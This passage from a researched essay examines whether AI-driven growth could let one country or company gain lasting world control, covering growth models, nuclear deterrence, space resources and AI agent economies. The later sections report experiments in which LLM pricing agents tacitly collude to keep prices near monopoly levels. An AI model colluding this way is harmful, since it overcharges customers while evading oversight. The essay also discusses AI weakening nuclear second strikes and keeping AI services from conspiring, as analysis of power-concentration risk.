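He later decided this was too pessimistic about the company. The race would begin only when software progress slowed, because competitors couldn't catch up before then, and by that time the company's AI would be much better than the first AGI. A reader also noted that the doublings could start slowly. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings, a company with an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would still reach its target in about nine months.

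After these corrections, Davidson thought the most plausible case was one in which the company had a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time that started at a month and then fell. The doubling time would have to fall because capital that doubled every month would reach only $16 trillion after six months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail, partly because a government would have strong national security reasons to step in.

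### Whether growth would accelerate

All of this assumes that AI would accelerate growth, which most economists do not expect. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments and judge explosive growth about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all human work. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak.

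Their main argument in favour is that AI would turn labour into something an economy can build. They write output as Y = AK^β, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, A is the level of technology, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Research improves A, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

where λ/φ measures how well research pays off. An estimate for the American economy puts it at 0.32, so β has to be more than 0.68. If twice as many machines and AI workers could produce twice as much, β would be 1 and the economy would pass easily.

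But with these figures growth accelerates much more gently than in Davidson's equation. If β is 1 and research results are proportional to research effort, doubling the economy eventually raises its growth rate by only about 18%. A completely isolated leader that started with 60% of output would then have about 76% after growing 100-fold, compared with 98% in Davidson's version. It would still pass 99% after growing a million-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from current land and energy use that Earth has room for at least a 100-fold expansion, but physical limits could stop growth long before a million-fold one.

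Growth can also be very fast without accelerating. In the second argument, technology stands still and the economy builds more AI workers. If building one that could replace a person cost about $15,000, an economy that invested a fifth of its income could grow by more than 30% a year. The rate would be constant, so two countries that invested the same fraction would keep their relative sizes.

A lead in investment or timing would still matter. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses work by Korinek and Suh, in which growth settles at 18% a year after full automation. If the United States reached that rate while everyone else stayed at 3%, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in about eight years. Its share would stop rising once the others reached 18% too.

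Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, and give each less than a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth. They admit that they apply their models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Many economists put much more weight on bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. Computers do arithmetic millions of times faster than people, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. He expects growth to speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of tasks. By Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula, output could rise 100-fold if people still had to do a tenth of all tasks and machines did the rest almost for free. It would rise only eightfold if people had to do a quarter of the tasks and the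 tasks were harder to substitute for one another.

Forecasts differ widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites two forecasts from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that people might not detect a growth explosion until after 2100. Even if output rose 4% in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the US share of world output would rise only from 25% to 25.7%. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that even this scenario assumes automation will come too late, and forecasts growth of at least 30%.

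Acceleration looks easier in other recent models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines faster research with the extra money a growing economy can spend on research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors makes output grow without limit within six years. Slow tasks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that after full automation the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months, if returns to research held up and no other bottleneck appeared. It also finds that the gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

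Most of these models treat the world, or one country, as a single economy, so they don't show who would benefit. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three ways for AI to speed up its own development would sustain acceleration: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip designs and chipmaking technology, and 80% for the production of more chips. Software would be the easiest of these for one country to keep to itself. Chips are more likely to sustain acceleration, but they currently depend on companies in several countries.

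Data could also make the leader depend on other countries. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth stays finite if an economy accumulates only data or only machines, but accumulating both can make growth explosive. A leader that sold its AI abroad could learn from billions of foreign users, and it would lose that source of data if it closed its borders.

### Countries without the best AI

Most countries have no chance of leading. Anton Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that 193 countries have no developer of frontier AI that they can tax or regulate. He expects them to keep getting richer while losing influence. If a country with 3% of world output grew by 3% a year while all the others grew by 15%, its people would have 80% more after 20 years, but its share of world output would fall to about 0.3%. It would then have little to offer or withhold in a negotiation.

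Leicht thinks the leaders have good reasons to limit foreign access, since they worry about distillation and misuse and are short of computing power. Anthropic's first list of organizations with access to its Mythos model, in April 2026, included none outside the United States. The American government objected when Anthropic wanted to expand the list. It later used export controls in a dispute with the company and, in Leicht's account, effectively cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5. By late May, a few American firms had used the most capable model for two months longer than their competitors. Such a lead matters little for automating a company's accounts, but it could matter a great deal in cyberattacks or financial trading, where each side's results depend on how good the other side's AI is.

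Countries might respond by protecting their own AI companies, which Leicht considers a trap. Worse AI would make their other industries less competitive, so these would need protection too, and reopening the economy would become more painful each year. South Korea and Taiwan protected industries that later competed successfully abroad, but their economies were growing faster than the rest of the world during that period. Leicht doubts that ageing European economies could do the same while AI made the leading economies grow even faster.

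Leicht would rather see other countries trade for access to AI. A country with land and electricity could host American data centres in return for a guaranteed share of the AI that runs on them. Breaking the deal would be costly for the United States because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Other countries could specialize in things that AI companies need and can't yet make, such as Dutch chip tools, South Korean memory or German and Japanese machinery. Leicht admits that no such position is permanent.

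*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes what could happen to countries with nothing of this kind to sell. Colonial powers exploited poor countries but needed their labour and raw materials. In the paper's worst scenario, a few regions with their own AGI no longer need either. In its most hopeful scenario, AI makes expertise so cheap that people in remote places get the same medical care and education as people in rich cities. That could happen even if their governments had no influence over the companies supplying the AI, as long as those companies kept selling it.

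## Whether an economic lead becomes lasting control

A country that produced nearly all of the world's output might still be unable to control other countries. Davidson treats outgrowing the world as a route to a decisive strategic advantage, but sets military questions aside. Sam Winter-Levy, who works on national security and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that this leaves out the main obstacle, nuclear deterrence. The American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons.

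### What a second strike protects

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. Before 1945, a state that wanted to resist coercion needed a strong army, and therefore a large population and economy. A second strike requires only that enough warheads survive and reach their targets. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear-armed states are decided less by which side is stronger than by which side cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of war. Nuclear-armed states are hardest to coerce over their territory or the survival of their governments.

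Nuclear deterrence protects what a state already has much better than it protects the state's share of future growth. Russia can credibly threaten nuclear war to keep Moscow, but hardly to stop American factories from doubling their output every year. A leader could outgrow the rest of the world without doing anything its rivals would go to war over, and deterrence would limit only what it could do afterwards. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons, and many of them have no ally that would use such weapons on their behalf. A leader with 99% of world output might dictate terms to these unprotected countries while still having to bargain with the other eight nuclear powers.

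### How AI could weaken deterrence

*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) describes three ways AI might take away a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher so that an attacker could destroy them all at once. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles launched in response. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three will remain very difficult.

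Submarines are especially hard to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An AI system might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But navies can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and crews of mobile launchers on land can hide their vehicles under netting or drive faster. A country can make an attacker's AI less reliable in these ways without having good AI of its own. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the analyst Edward Geist thinks AI may help armies deceive each other more than it helps them see.

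The attacker also has to destroy every target at once. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99^110, or about 33%. For a 95% chance of complete success, it would need a 99.95% chance against each target. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real targets. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A sensor that made the oceans transparent would expose every submarine at the same time, so one discovery could improve the attacker's chances far more than this calculation implies.

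Cutting off the order to retaliate would not necessarily prevent retaliation. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may instruct them to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. 80,000 Hours' guests think cyberattacks are the most likely way for AI to damage these systems, and also the hardest to assess.

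Missile defence depends more directly on money. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, analyses it with the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, the leader's interceptors then cost $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction from $10 million.

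Pimpale's evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and 21 to 22% on administration. If AI did all of this work at no cost, the companies' costs would fall by between a half and just over two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would require much cheaper production and components as well. Pimpale thinks components could become cheaper, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

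A rich enough leader could defend itself against missiles even if interceptors cost much more than the missiles they stop. If its economy is 99 times as large as everyone else's combined, it can spend $10 on interceptors for every $1 its rivals spend on missiles and use only a small share of its income. Economic size would then regain some of the importance it lost because of nuclear weapons. How much is uncertain, because rivals can add cheap decoys to their missiles or smuggle bombs across the border. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might be able to stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

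Davidson accepted that he should have discussed deterrence, but replied that a country that had outgrown the world would also have a huge lead in technology, and could probably use it to eventually remove its rivals' ability to launch a second strike. Present-day Russia and North Korea are not tests of this claim, because neither faces an opponent whose weapons are half a century more advanced than its own. For example, the submarines of 1945 had to come near the surface regularly for air to recharge their batteries, and would not last long against a modern navy.

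Whether an economic lead becomes lasting control depends largely on whether rivals can adapt as fast as the leader advances. Winter-Levy agrees that very rapid progress in AI could create dangerous periods when they cannot. For part of the Cold War, the American navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well because they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. If the leader filled the ocean with new sensors, a rival would notice and could respond, but it might not notice that the leader's computers had become much better at interpreting existing sensor data.

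Even a leading power that could disarm its rivals might not try. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a prediction, which nobody could check, that the strike would work. If the prediction was wrong, the country might lose its cities.

Rivals that expected to lose their deterrent would also have reasons to act early. They could build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI or propose a treaty, though Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign one that benefited only its rivals. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) presents a dilemma. If deterrence survives AGI, the country that wins the AI race cannot rule the others, and if it does not survive, states may take great risks to avoid losing.

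A reader of Davidson's essay suggested that the leader could make retaliation bearable by moving its industry into space. The factories there would have to make nearly all their own parts, or the destruction of suppliers on Earth would stop them too. The leader's government also values its people, and a rival could still threaten to destroy their cities as long as most of them lived on Earth.

### Claims on the solar system

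Space also contains most of the resources an advanced economy could use. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much, and less than a billionth of that reaches the Earth. If humanity's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's entire output after 44 years. Davidson argues in his essay for Forethought that a country could use a temporary lead to claim nearly all of this energy and then keep its position permanently.

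If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the Sun's energy. Its share would be permanent but no larger than before. A lead grows only if the larger country can claim more than its proportional share. Suppose that each country's claim is proportional to its output raised to some power m. If the two outputs are a and b, the first country gets

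aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ)

of the total. With outputs of 60 and 40, the larger country's share depends on m as follows:

| m | Larger country's share of the new resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the solar system, which would require m to be at least 5.4. He leaves the question open.

A head start could produce a lopsided outcome. Suppose solar collectors can build more solar collectors and double in number every year, and one country launches its first collectors three years before the other. When the collectors run out of room, the first country has eight times as many as the second, or 89% of the total, whatever the sizes of the two economies on Earth. With a ten-year head start, it would have 99.9%. This assumes that the second country never builds faster and that neither attacks the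 other.

Other countries might well interfere once they saw that an economic lead was becoming lasting control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to claim territory in space, but no court or police force can make a great power obey it. Since 2015, American law has also let companies own what they mine there. Forethought also raises the possibility that the leading country could credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, giving them less reason to resist.

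Nuclear deterrence is weaker in space than on Earth, because few governments would believe a threat to destroy New York over empty orbits near Mercury. The threat would be more believable if the rival making it understood that keeping any independence depended on those orbits. Rivals would have the most leverage early on, while the leader's space industry was small and still depended on launch sites that a missile could hit.

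### The race to the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what would happen if the first colonists to reach each unowned star could keep it. Colonists land at a star, build up resources there, and then launch "seeds" to other stars. Different colonies want different things and can choose their own strategies. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier descend from those who always did whatever kept them in front, regardless of what most people wanted.

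Colonists who stay longer at a star produce more seeds but spread more slowly. If stars are 10 light years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who spend 20 years at each star cover 1,000 light years in 4,000 years. Those who spend a century at each star need 12,000 years, and find that the faster colonists have already occupied every star along the way.

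How early colonists can leave depends on how many seeds survive. If N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive, the colony founds an average of

G = N/A

new colonies at the frontier. If G were above 1, some colonists could launch a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and still pull ahead without dying out. This pressure continues until G falls to 1. At the frontier, each colony therefore spends its resources on a great many seeds, of which only one on average founds another colony.

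Sturdier seeds are extremely valuable under these conditions. If the risk of destruction is the same in every light year, doubling how far a seed can penetrate halves the exponent in the number of seeds a colony must launch. A thousand very hard seeds can then be worth as much as a million that penetrate half as far, or a trillion that penetrate a quarter as far. Few colonists stay behind the frontier in this model, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up, so a region they passed through long ago might look almost deserted.

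Hanson's result depends on a long series of short trips. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers probes that travel far enough to complete settlement in only a few generations, which leaves much less time for selection. But in its model, when two groups of the same species race and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other.

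Near the speed of light, even a modest lead in resources can decide which power reaches a distant galaxy first. Suppose two powers each send a probe to a galaxy a billion light years away, and one gives its probe 50% more energy. If the weaker power's probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, the stronger power's travels at 99.5% and arrives about 5 million years earlier, ignoring dust and the expansion of space. A lead that stayed at 60–40 when the powers divided the solar system could therefore become a 100–0 division of distant galaxies, unless they agreed on shares before launching.

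Two rival powers might agree not to race, since a race would waste resources on both sides. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Hal Finney had suggested, in an email-list message that Hanson (2000) answered, that whoever began the colonization could build principles into the daughter colonies that would stop them from racing. A single power could do this if it knew how, but several powers would also have to agree on the principles and check one another's probes.

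### When nothing is left to invent

Hanson assumes that technology no longer improves, which he finds plausible once people know the laws of physics well and have explored the possible designs thoroughly. At technological maturity, followers can catch up because the leader is no longer making progress. The leader could keep its methods secret, but its followers would have a fixed target and all the time they needed to rediscover them.

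Davidson's leader with 90% of world output could own 60% of all resources and get six times as much output from each unit as everyone else. Its share of output would then fall to 60% when the others also reached maturity, unless it had first used its better technology to claim more of the resources.

The accelerating growth that lets a leader pull away also has to end. A civilization already using the whole solar system can gain resources only by reaching more stars, and the volume of space it can reach grows no faster than the cube of time. Its growth rate t years after the expansion begins is therefore at most 3/t, or 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000.

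Technological maturity also removes some reasons for trade. Comparative advantage shrinks when everyone uses the best technology, and an economy with the energy of a star would probably gain little from a larger market. But the two sides would still own different resources, such as metals or hydrogen, and want different things.

Differences in what people want could be worth a great deal. Suppose MacAskill's environmentalists and utilitarians each start with half of the Earth and half of the distant galaxies. The environmentalists place 90% of the total value on the Earth and 10% on the galaxies, and the utilitarians do the reverse, so each group starts with 50% of what it would like to have. If they trade so that the environmentalists get all of the Earth and the utilitarians get all of the galaxies, each has 90%. That is a gain of 80%, ten times the gain Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimated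 for Hungary from all its foreign trade. Gains from trade therefore need not shrink at maturity, but they would come from owning something others want and no longer from being good at making it, so a group without any resources would get nothing.

Trade in ordinary goods and the diffusion of technology matter mainly during the transition, which could last only a few decades. But they could affect everything afterwards, and the Sun will shine for another 5 billion years. If followers stay within a few months of the leader until someone can claim the solar system, several powers will probably be strong enough to take a share or insist on one. If the leader is years ahead by then, it may not have to share.

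These shares would be permanent only if nobody could take them by force. Mature powers would all know how to build the same weapons, so the outcome of a war between them would depend on their resources and on whether the best weapons favoured attack or defence, which nobody knows.

### Trade and control between the stars

The economist Paul Krugman wrote a partly joking paper in 1978 called *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*. Goods tie up capital while they travel, so their price on arrival has to cover the interest. Krugman showed that merchants should calculate this interest using clocks on the planets, which record more time than clocks on a fast ship. A trip to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, takes about eight and a half years at half the speed of light, and interest at 5% a year would add about 50% to the cost of the cargo.

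For goods shipped between stars, energy would cost far more than interest. Bringing one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 3.9 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $190 million at 5 cents each. Sending a message by laser would cost very little by comparison, so trade between stars would consist mostly of information. Designs and methods are probably the most valuable information that economies exchange today, but they would have no buyers at technological maturity. Works of art, observations of distant places and promises about future conduct might still have some.

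Distance also makes colonies hard to govern. If a colony 10 light years away rebelled, its government would hear about it 10 years later, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would need another 20 years to arrive. The rebels would have 30 years to prepare and the energy of a whole star, while the fleet would have only what it had brought. Settlers who had already left would also be hard to stop. If their ship travelled at 90% of the speed of light, an order to turn back sent 10 years after it left would take 90 years to reach it. Hanson assumes for similar reasons that nobody could enforce property rights in unoccupied stars.

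Theft would involve the same delays. A stolen design would be at least 10 years old when it arrived, so it would be nearly useless while technology was changing quickly. Once technology had matured, the thief would already have the design.

Destruction would be easier than conquest or theft. One kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 million tons of TNT. However, a civilization spread over millions of habitats around a star would be very hard to destroy completely, and the survivors could strike back. Deterrence might therefore be more secure between stars than it is on Earth, where missiles can reach a rival's cities and weapons within half an hour.

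A government that could not send orders or troops in time would have to rely on the values colonists held when they left. Bostrom describes a singleton that has no ruler but in which everyone shares the same fundamental values, and it could survive delays that would break up an empire. It would last only if those values did not change over thousands of generations, and in Hanson's model competition at the frontier selects for colonists who abandon any value that slows them down. A power that controlled the solar system when the first probes left could at least try to give them all the same values. If three rival powers launched their own probes, they would probably spread their divisions to other star systems.

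## Whether an economy of many AI agents would stay divided

Long before anyone launches a probe to another star, AI agents that work, trade and manage property could outnumber people. Even billions of them would not necessarily make the economy multipolar. Agents with the same owner or the same goals can act as one power, and agents with different owners may gain by uniting.

### Ems, services and agents

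Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of an economy of artificial minds. An em is a software copy of a particular person's brain that can do that person's work. Businesses scan the most productive people and run many copies of them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) explains that businesses keep adding copies as long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, so wages fall and rents rise until the two are equal. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, to think roughly a thousand times as fast as humans, and to crowd into a few very dense cities. In his scenario, the em economy doubles about every month, and humans live on their investments instead of wages.

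All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust each other easily. But a firm needs many skills, so it hires from many clans, and a city needs many firms. Power in the em world therefore stays divided for much the same reasons that Hanson gives for today's economy. Even so, there could be far fewer centers of power than ems. Suppose there are 300 clans whose sizes follow the usual pattern for cities, with the second half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and so on. The largest clan would contain 16% of all ems, and the ten largest 47%.

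Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an economy of *comprehensive AI services*, in which people use many AI systems that each do a limited task with a limited budget. One might design a bridge, another check the design, and a third train better checkers. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could do, including improve AI, but none of them would need long-term plans. Drexler thinks people could keep the systems from conspiring by having differently trained ones check one another. This explains how AI could be very powerful without being a single agent, but it does not guarantee that the services would have many owners. If one government owned them all, the world would have a single power even without a powerful AI agent.

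Companies now sell general AI models as agents that work on a task for hours. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that such agents could let firms grow beyond the usual limits on their size, because the agents exchange information almost instantly and need not dislike work. They cite a model in which firms merge or split depending on the cost of keeping different skills in one firm. In the model, as AI lowers this cost, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

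Customers might hardly notice such a switch. If 100 industries each have ten specialized firms, there are 1,000 firms. If ten giants replace them and each operates in every industry, customers in each industry still have ten sellers to choose from. Hadfield and Koh note that, for this reason, large firms need not have market power. But the number of independent owners would have fallen from 1,000 to ten.

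In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise them. They suggest auctions to share out resources fairly, and perhaps a separate currency to stop a crash among the agents from spreading to the human economy. They also cite early experiments in which people with more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals.

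Speed could turn a slight advantage in negotiation into a large one. Suppose each round of bargaining moves 0.1% of the weaker side's remaining wealth to the stronger side. After 1,000 rounds, the weaker side has lost 63% of its wealth. People who bargained once a week would take 19 years to reach this point, but agents that bargained once a minute would take 17 hours. The weaker side could stop trading if it noticed in time that it was losing more than it gained.

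### Copies and owners

Shulman argues that copies of one mind could form a *superorganism*, a group whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An em in this group would let its employer delete it after an hour's work and replace it with a copy saved when it was rested and alert. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times on short tasks. Frequent replacement would also keep the copies loyal, since none would live long enough for its values to change. A government could test one copy thoroughly and then staff its army and police with billions more. In a market where workers barely cover their costs, even a modest gain in productivity would let superorganisms outbid other ems for hardware.

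Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose only copies it could replace. If enough factories survived and the population doubled every month, as Hanson's em economy does, it would return to its original size in about 14 weeks.

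Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values on a large scale is difficult. Evolution and human organizations produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs may become impossible to merge, and a superorganism that kept replacing them with copies of one em would lose what they had learned. Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. Before being copied, an em could agree on what each copy would own and that a copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort. He therefore expects groups with shared values to become somewhat larger than today's, but not to span the world.

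Contracts are a good substitute for shared values when a court can enforce them. They would not help in Shulman's military example, because no court has authority over the two powers. Superorganisms may therefore threaten a divided order more through war than through productivity.

Copies of today's AI models already work for competing customers. Two firms can use the same model to negotiate against each other, because each copy takes most of its immediate goals from its instructions. But the company that runs the model can change every copy with one update or refuse to serve a customer. If 1,000 firms depended on four such companies, the four might be the real powers. Open-weight models reduce this danger, because their developer can't change or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Hadfield and Koh warn that a seller of AI agents could also help its customers collude by selling them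 agents that are good at keeping prices high.

### Pricing agents that learn to collude

Agents with different owners can also act in their common interest without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each program tracked how profitable different prices had been in different situations, usually chose the best, and occasionally tried another. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than they would have under competition. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

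Economists often measure collusion by how far profits have risen from the competitive level (0%) towards what a monopolist could earn (100%). In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the average was about 85% with two sellers and 56% with four. The pricing programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, too many for most real markets. Other economists suspect that such programs stop experimenting before they find out that a price cut would raise profits. If so, the high prices would be a mistake that better learners might correct.

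Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms. They told each copy to maximize long-run profit, but not that its competitor was an AI. They ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 rounds per run. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the instructions that stressed profit, and were lower with those that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

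Fish and colleagues also tested why the models kept prices high. When they replaced a model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model charged substantially more. A later version of their paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), AI agents choose how much to produce of several goods, and they divide the market between them. In the two-good version, each agent tends to withdraw from the good that the other makes more cheaply. This resembles the specialization Ricardo described, but each agent can also charge more because it no longer has a competitor.

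Most of these markets used copies of a single model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. Competition should have produced a price of 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
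| Four copies of Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four copies of Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four copies of DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four copies of GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two of Gemini, two of Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. This is a small example of Hanson's point that minds with identical values can still coordinate poorly. The market with one copy of each model came closest to competition, which suggests that variety among agents can help prevent collusion. But mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek appeared to increase collusion. None of the effects of mixing was statistically significant on the main test after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures at once.

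Similar behaviour has appeared in real markets. After pricing software became available to German petrol stations in 2017, margins rose where both stations in a local pair adopted it, but not where only one did.

Colluding sellers can be nearly as bad for customers as a single power. Customers in Lee's market would pay 54% more at the monopoly price than under competition. But collusion can also preserve division among the sellers. A firm with costs of 1.50 would lose money on every sale at the competitive price and might have to sell itself to a rival, but it could easily survive at a price of 2.05.

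### Peace as a gain from trade

Governments can make a similar bargain over weapons. Suppose two powers each produce 100 and spend 20 of it on arms only because the other does, leaving each with 80. If they both disarmed and contributed 5 each to a joint body strong enough to stop either from rearming, each would have 95, a gain of 19%. That is about ten times what Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimated the United States gains from all its foreign trade.

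Such a body could defeat any member and collect its fee by force, so it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it only inspected arms factories. The self-interest that leads rivals to trade could therefore also lead them to give up their independence. The American states accepted a common government in 1788, partly for defence, and the Civil War later showed that they could not leave it.

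AI could make such bargains easier to enforce. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. Each power could hand its decision to a program that disarms if the other side's program is identical and arms otherwise. A power that would get 95 if both disarmed, 80 if both armed and 120 if it alone armed would normally be tempted to cheat. But if it submitted a different program in order to arm, the other side would arm too, and it would get only 80.

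This works only if each side knows that the program it has read is really in control and that the other side has no hidden weapons factory. Reading the billions of numbers in a neural network also reveals little about what the network will do.

Shulman suggests joint inspection teams containing trusted copies from each side. The teams would work inside software that all sides could examine, and could send only short public messages, to prevent them from passing on secrets in code. The governments would regularly reset them to an earlier state, erasing what they had learned about a country's defences. Each member could raise the alarm independently. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could join such a system and eventually form a global singleton.

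The members would still have to worry that the joint body might turn against them. If a power in the example would lose everything in that case, joining would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 16%, since 95 × 0.84 is about 80. Governments currently spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. If a joint body cost 0.5% of output, they should accept a risk of only about 2%. These figures leave out the damage a war would do, which would justify accepting a greater risk, but they help to explain why governments that spend little on defence show little interest in a world government.

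Rivals may also disagree about who would win. Suppose the two powers expect that, without a union, one of them will eventually get everything. Together they would have 160 left after paying for arms, compared with 190 if they united. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 112, and no division of 190 can satisfy both. If they are equally confident, they can agree only when each puts its chance at about 59% or less. AI negotiators could make agreement harder. Hadfield and Koh point out that each side has a reason to choose a negotiator that refuses to compromise, and two such negotiators may never agree.

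### What lasting division would require

An economy can stay divided only if no member can outgrow all the others. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents produce training data as they work, and that a company can pass the resulting improvements to all copies of its agents. If each doubling of experience cut costs by 10%, a company with 16 times its rival's experience would have 34% lower costs. So far, followers have made up for such disadvantages by copying, and the leading model has changed every few weeks. This gives the economy some protection for now, but that protection would disappear if the leaders stopped selling their best models and kept what they learned to themselves.

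Defence also has to be cheap enough compared with attack. If an attacker must spend *c* times as much as the defenders, an alliance needs a share of total military power greater than

c/(1 + c)

to conquer everyone else. Suppose there are ten equal powers. If attack costs three times as much as defence, eight of them could conquer the other two, but seven could not conquer the other three. If attack costs half as much as defence, four could conquer the other six. Cheap defence has a second advantage for a divided world, because it reduces the benefit of uniting. If each power could protect itself for 4% of its output, none would pay 5% for a joint body. Nuclear weapons now protect a few states well, but nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence in the long run.

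Mergers are harder to prevent. The American government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was much stronger than the company. A participant in the discussion of *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* observes that a monopolies commission able to overcome any challenge would itself be a singleton. Without such a commission, the smaller powers would have to unite against any group that grew too large. European states did this against Napoleon, but the rivals of the Chinese state of Qin failed to stay united, and Qin conquered the last six of them between 230 and 221 BC. Mergers between AI companies might also be hard to detect, since two companies with separate names could have the same owners or let the same model make their decisions.

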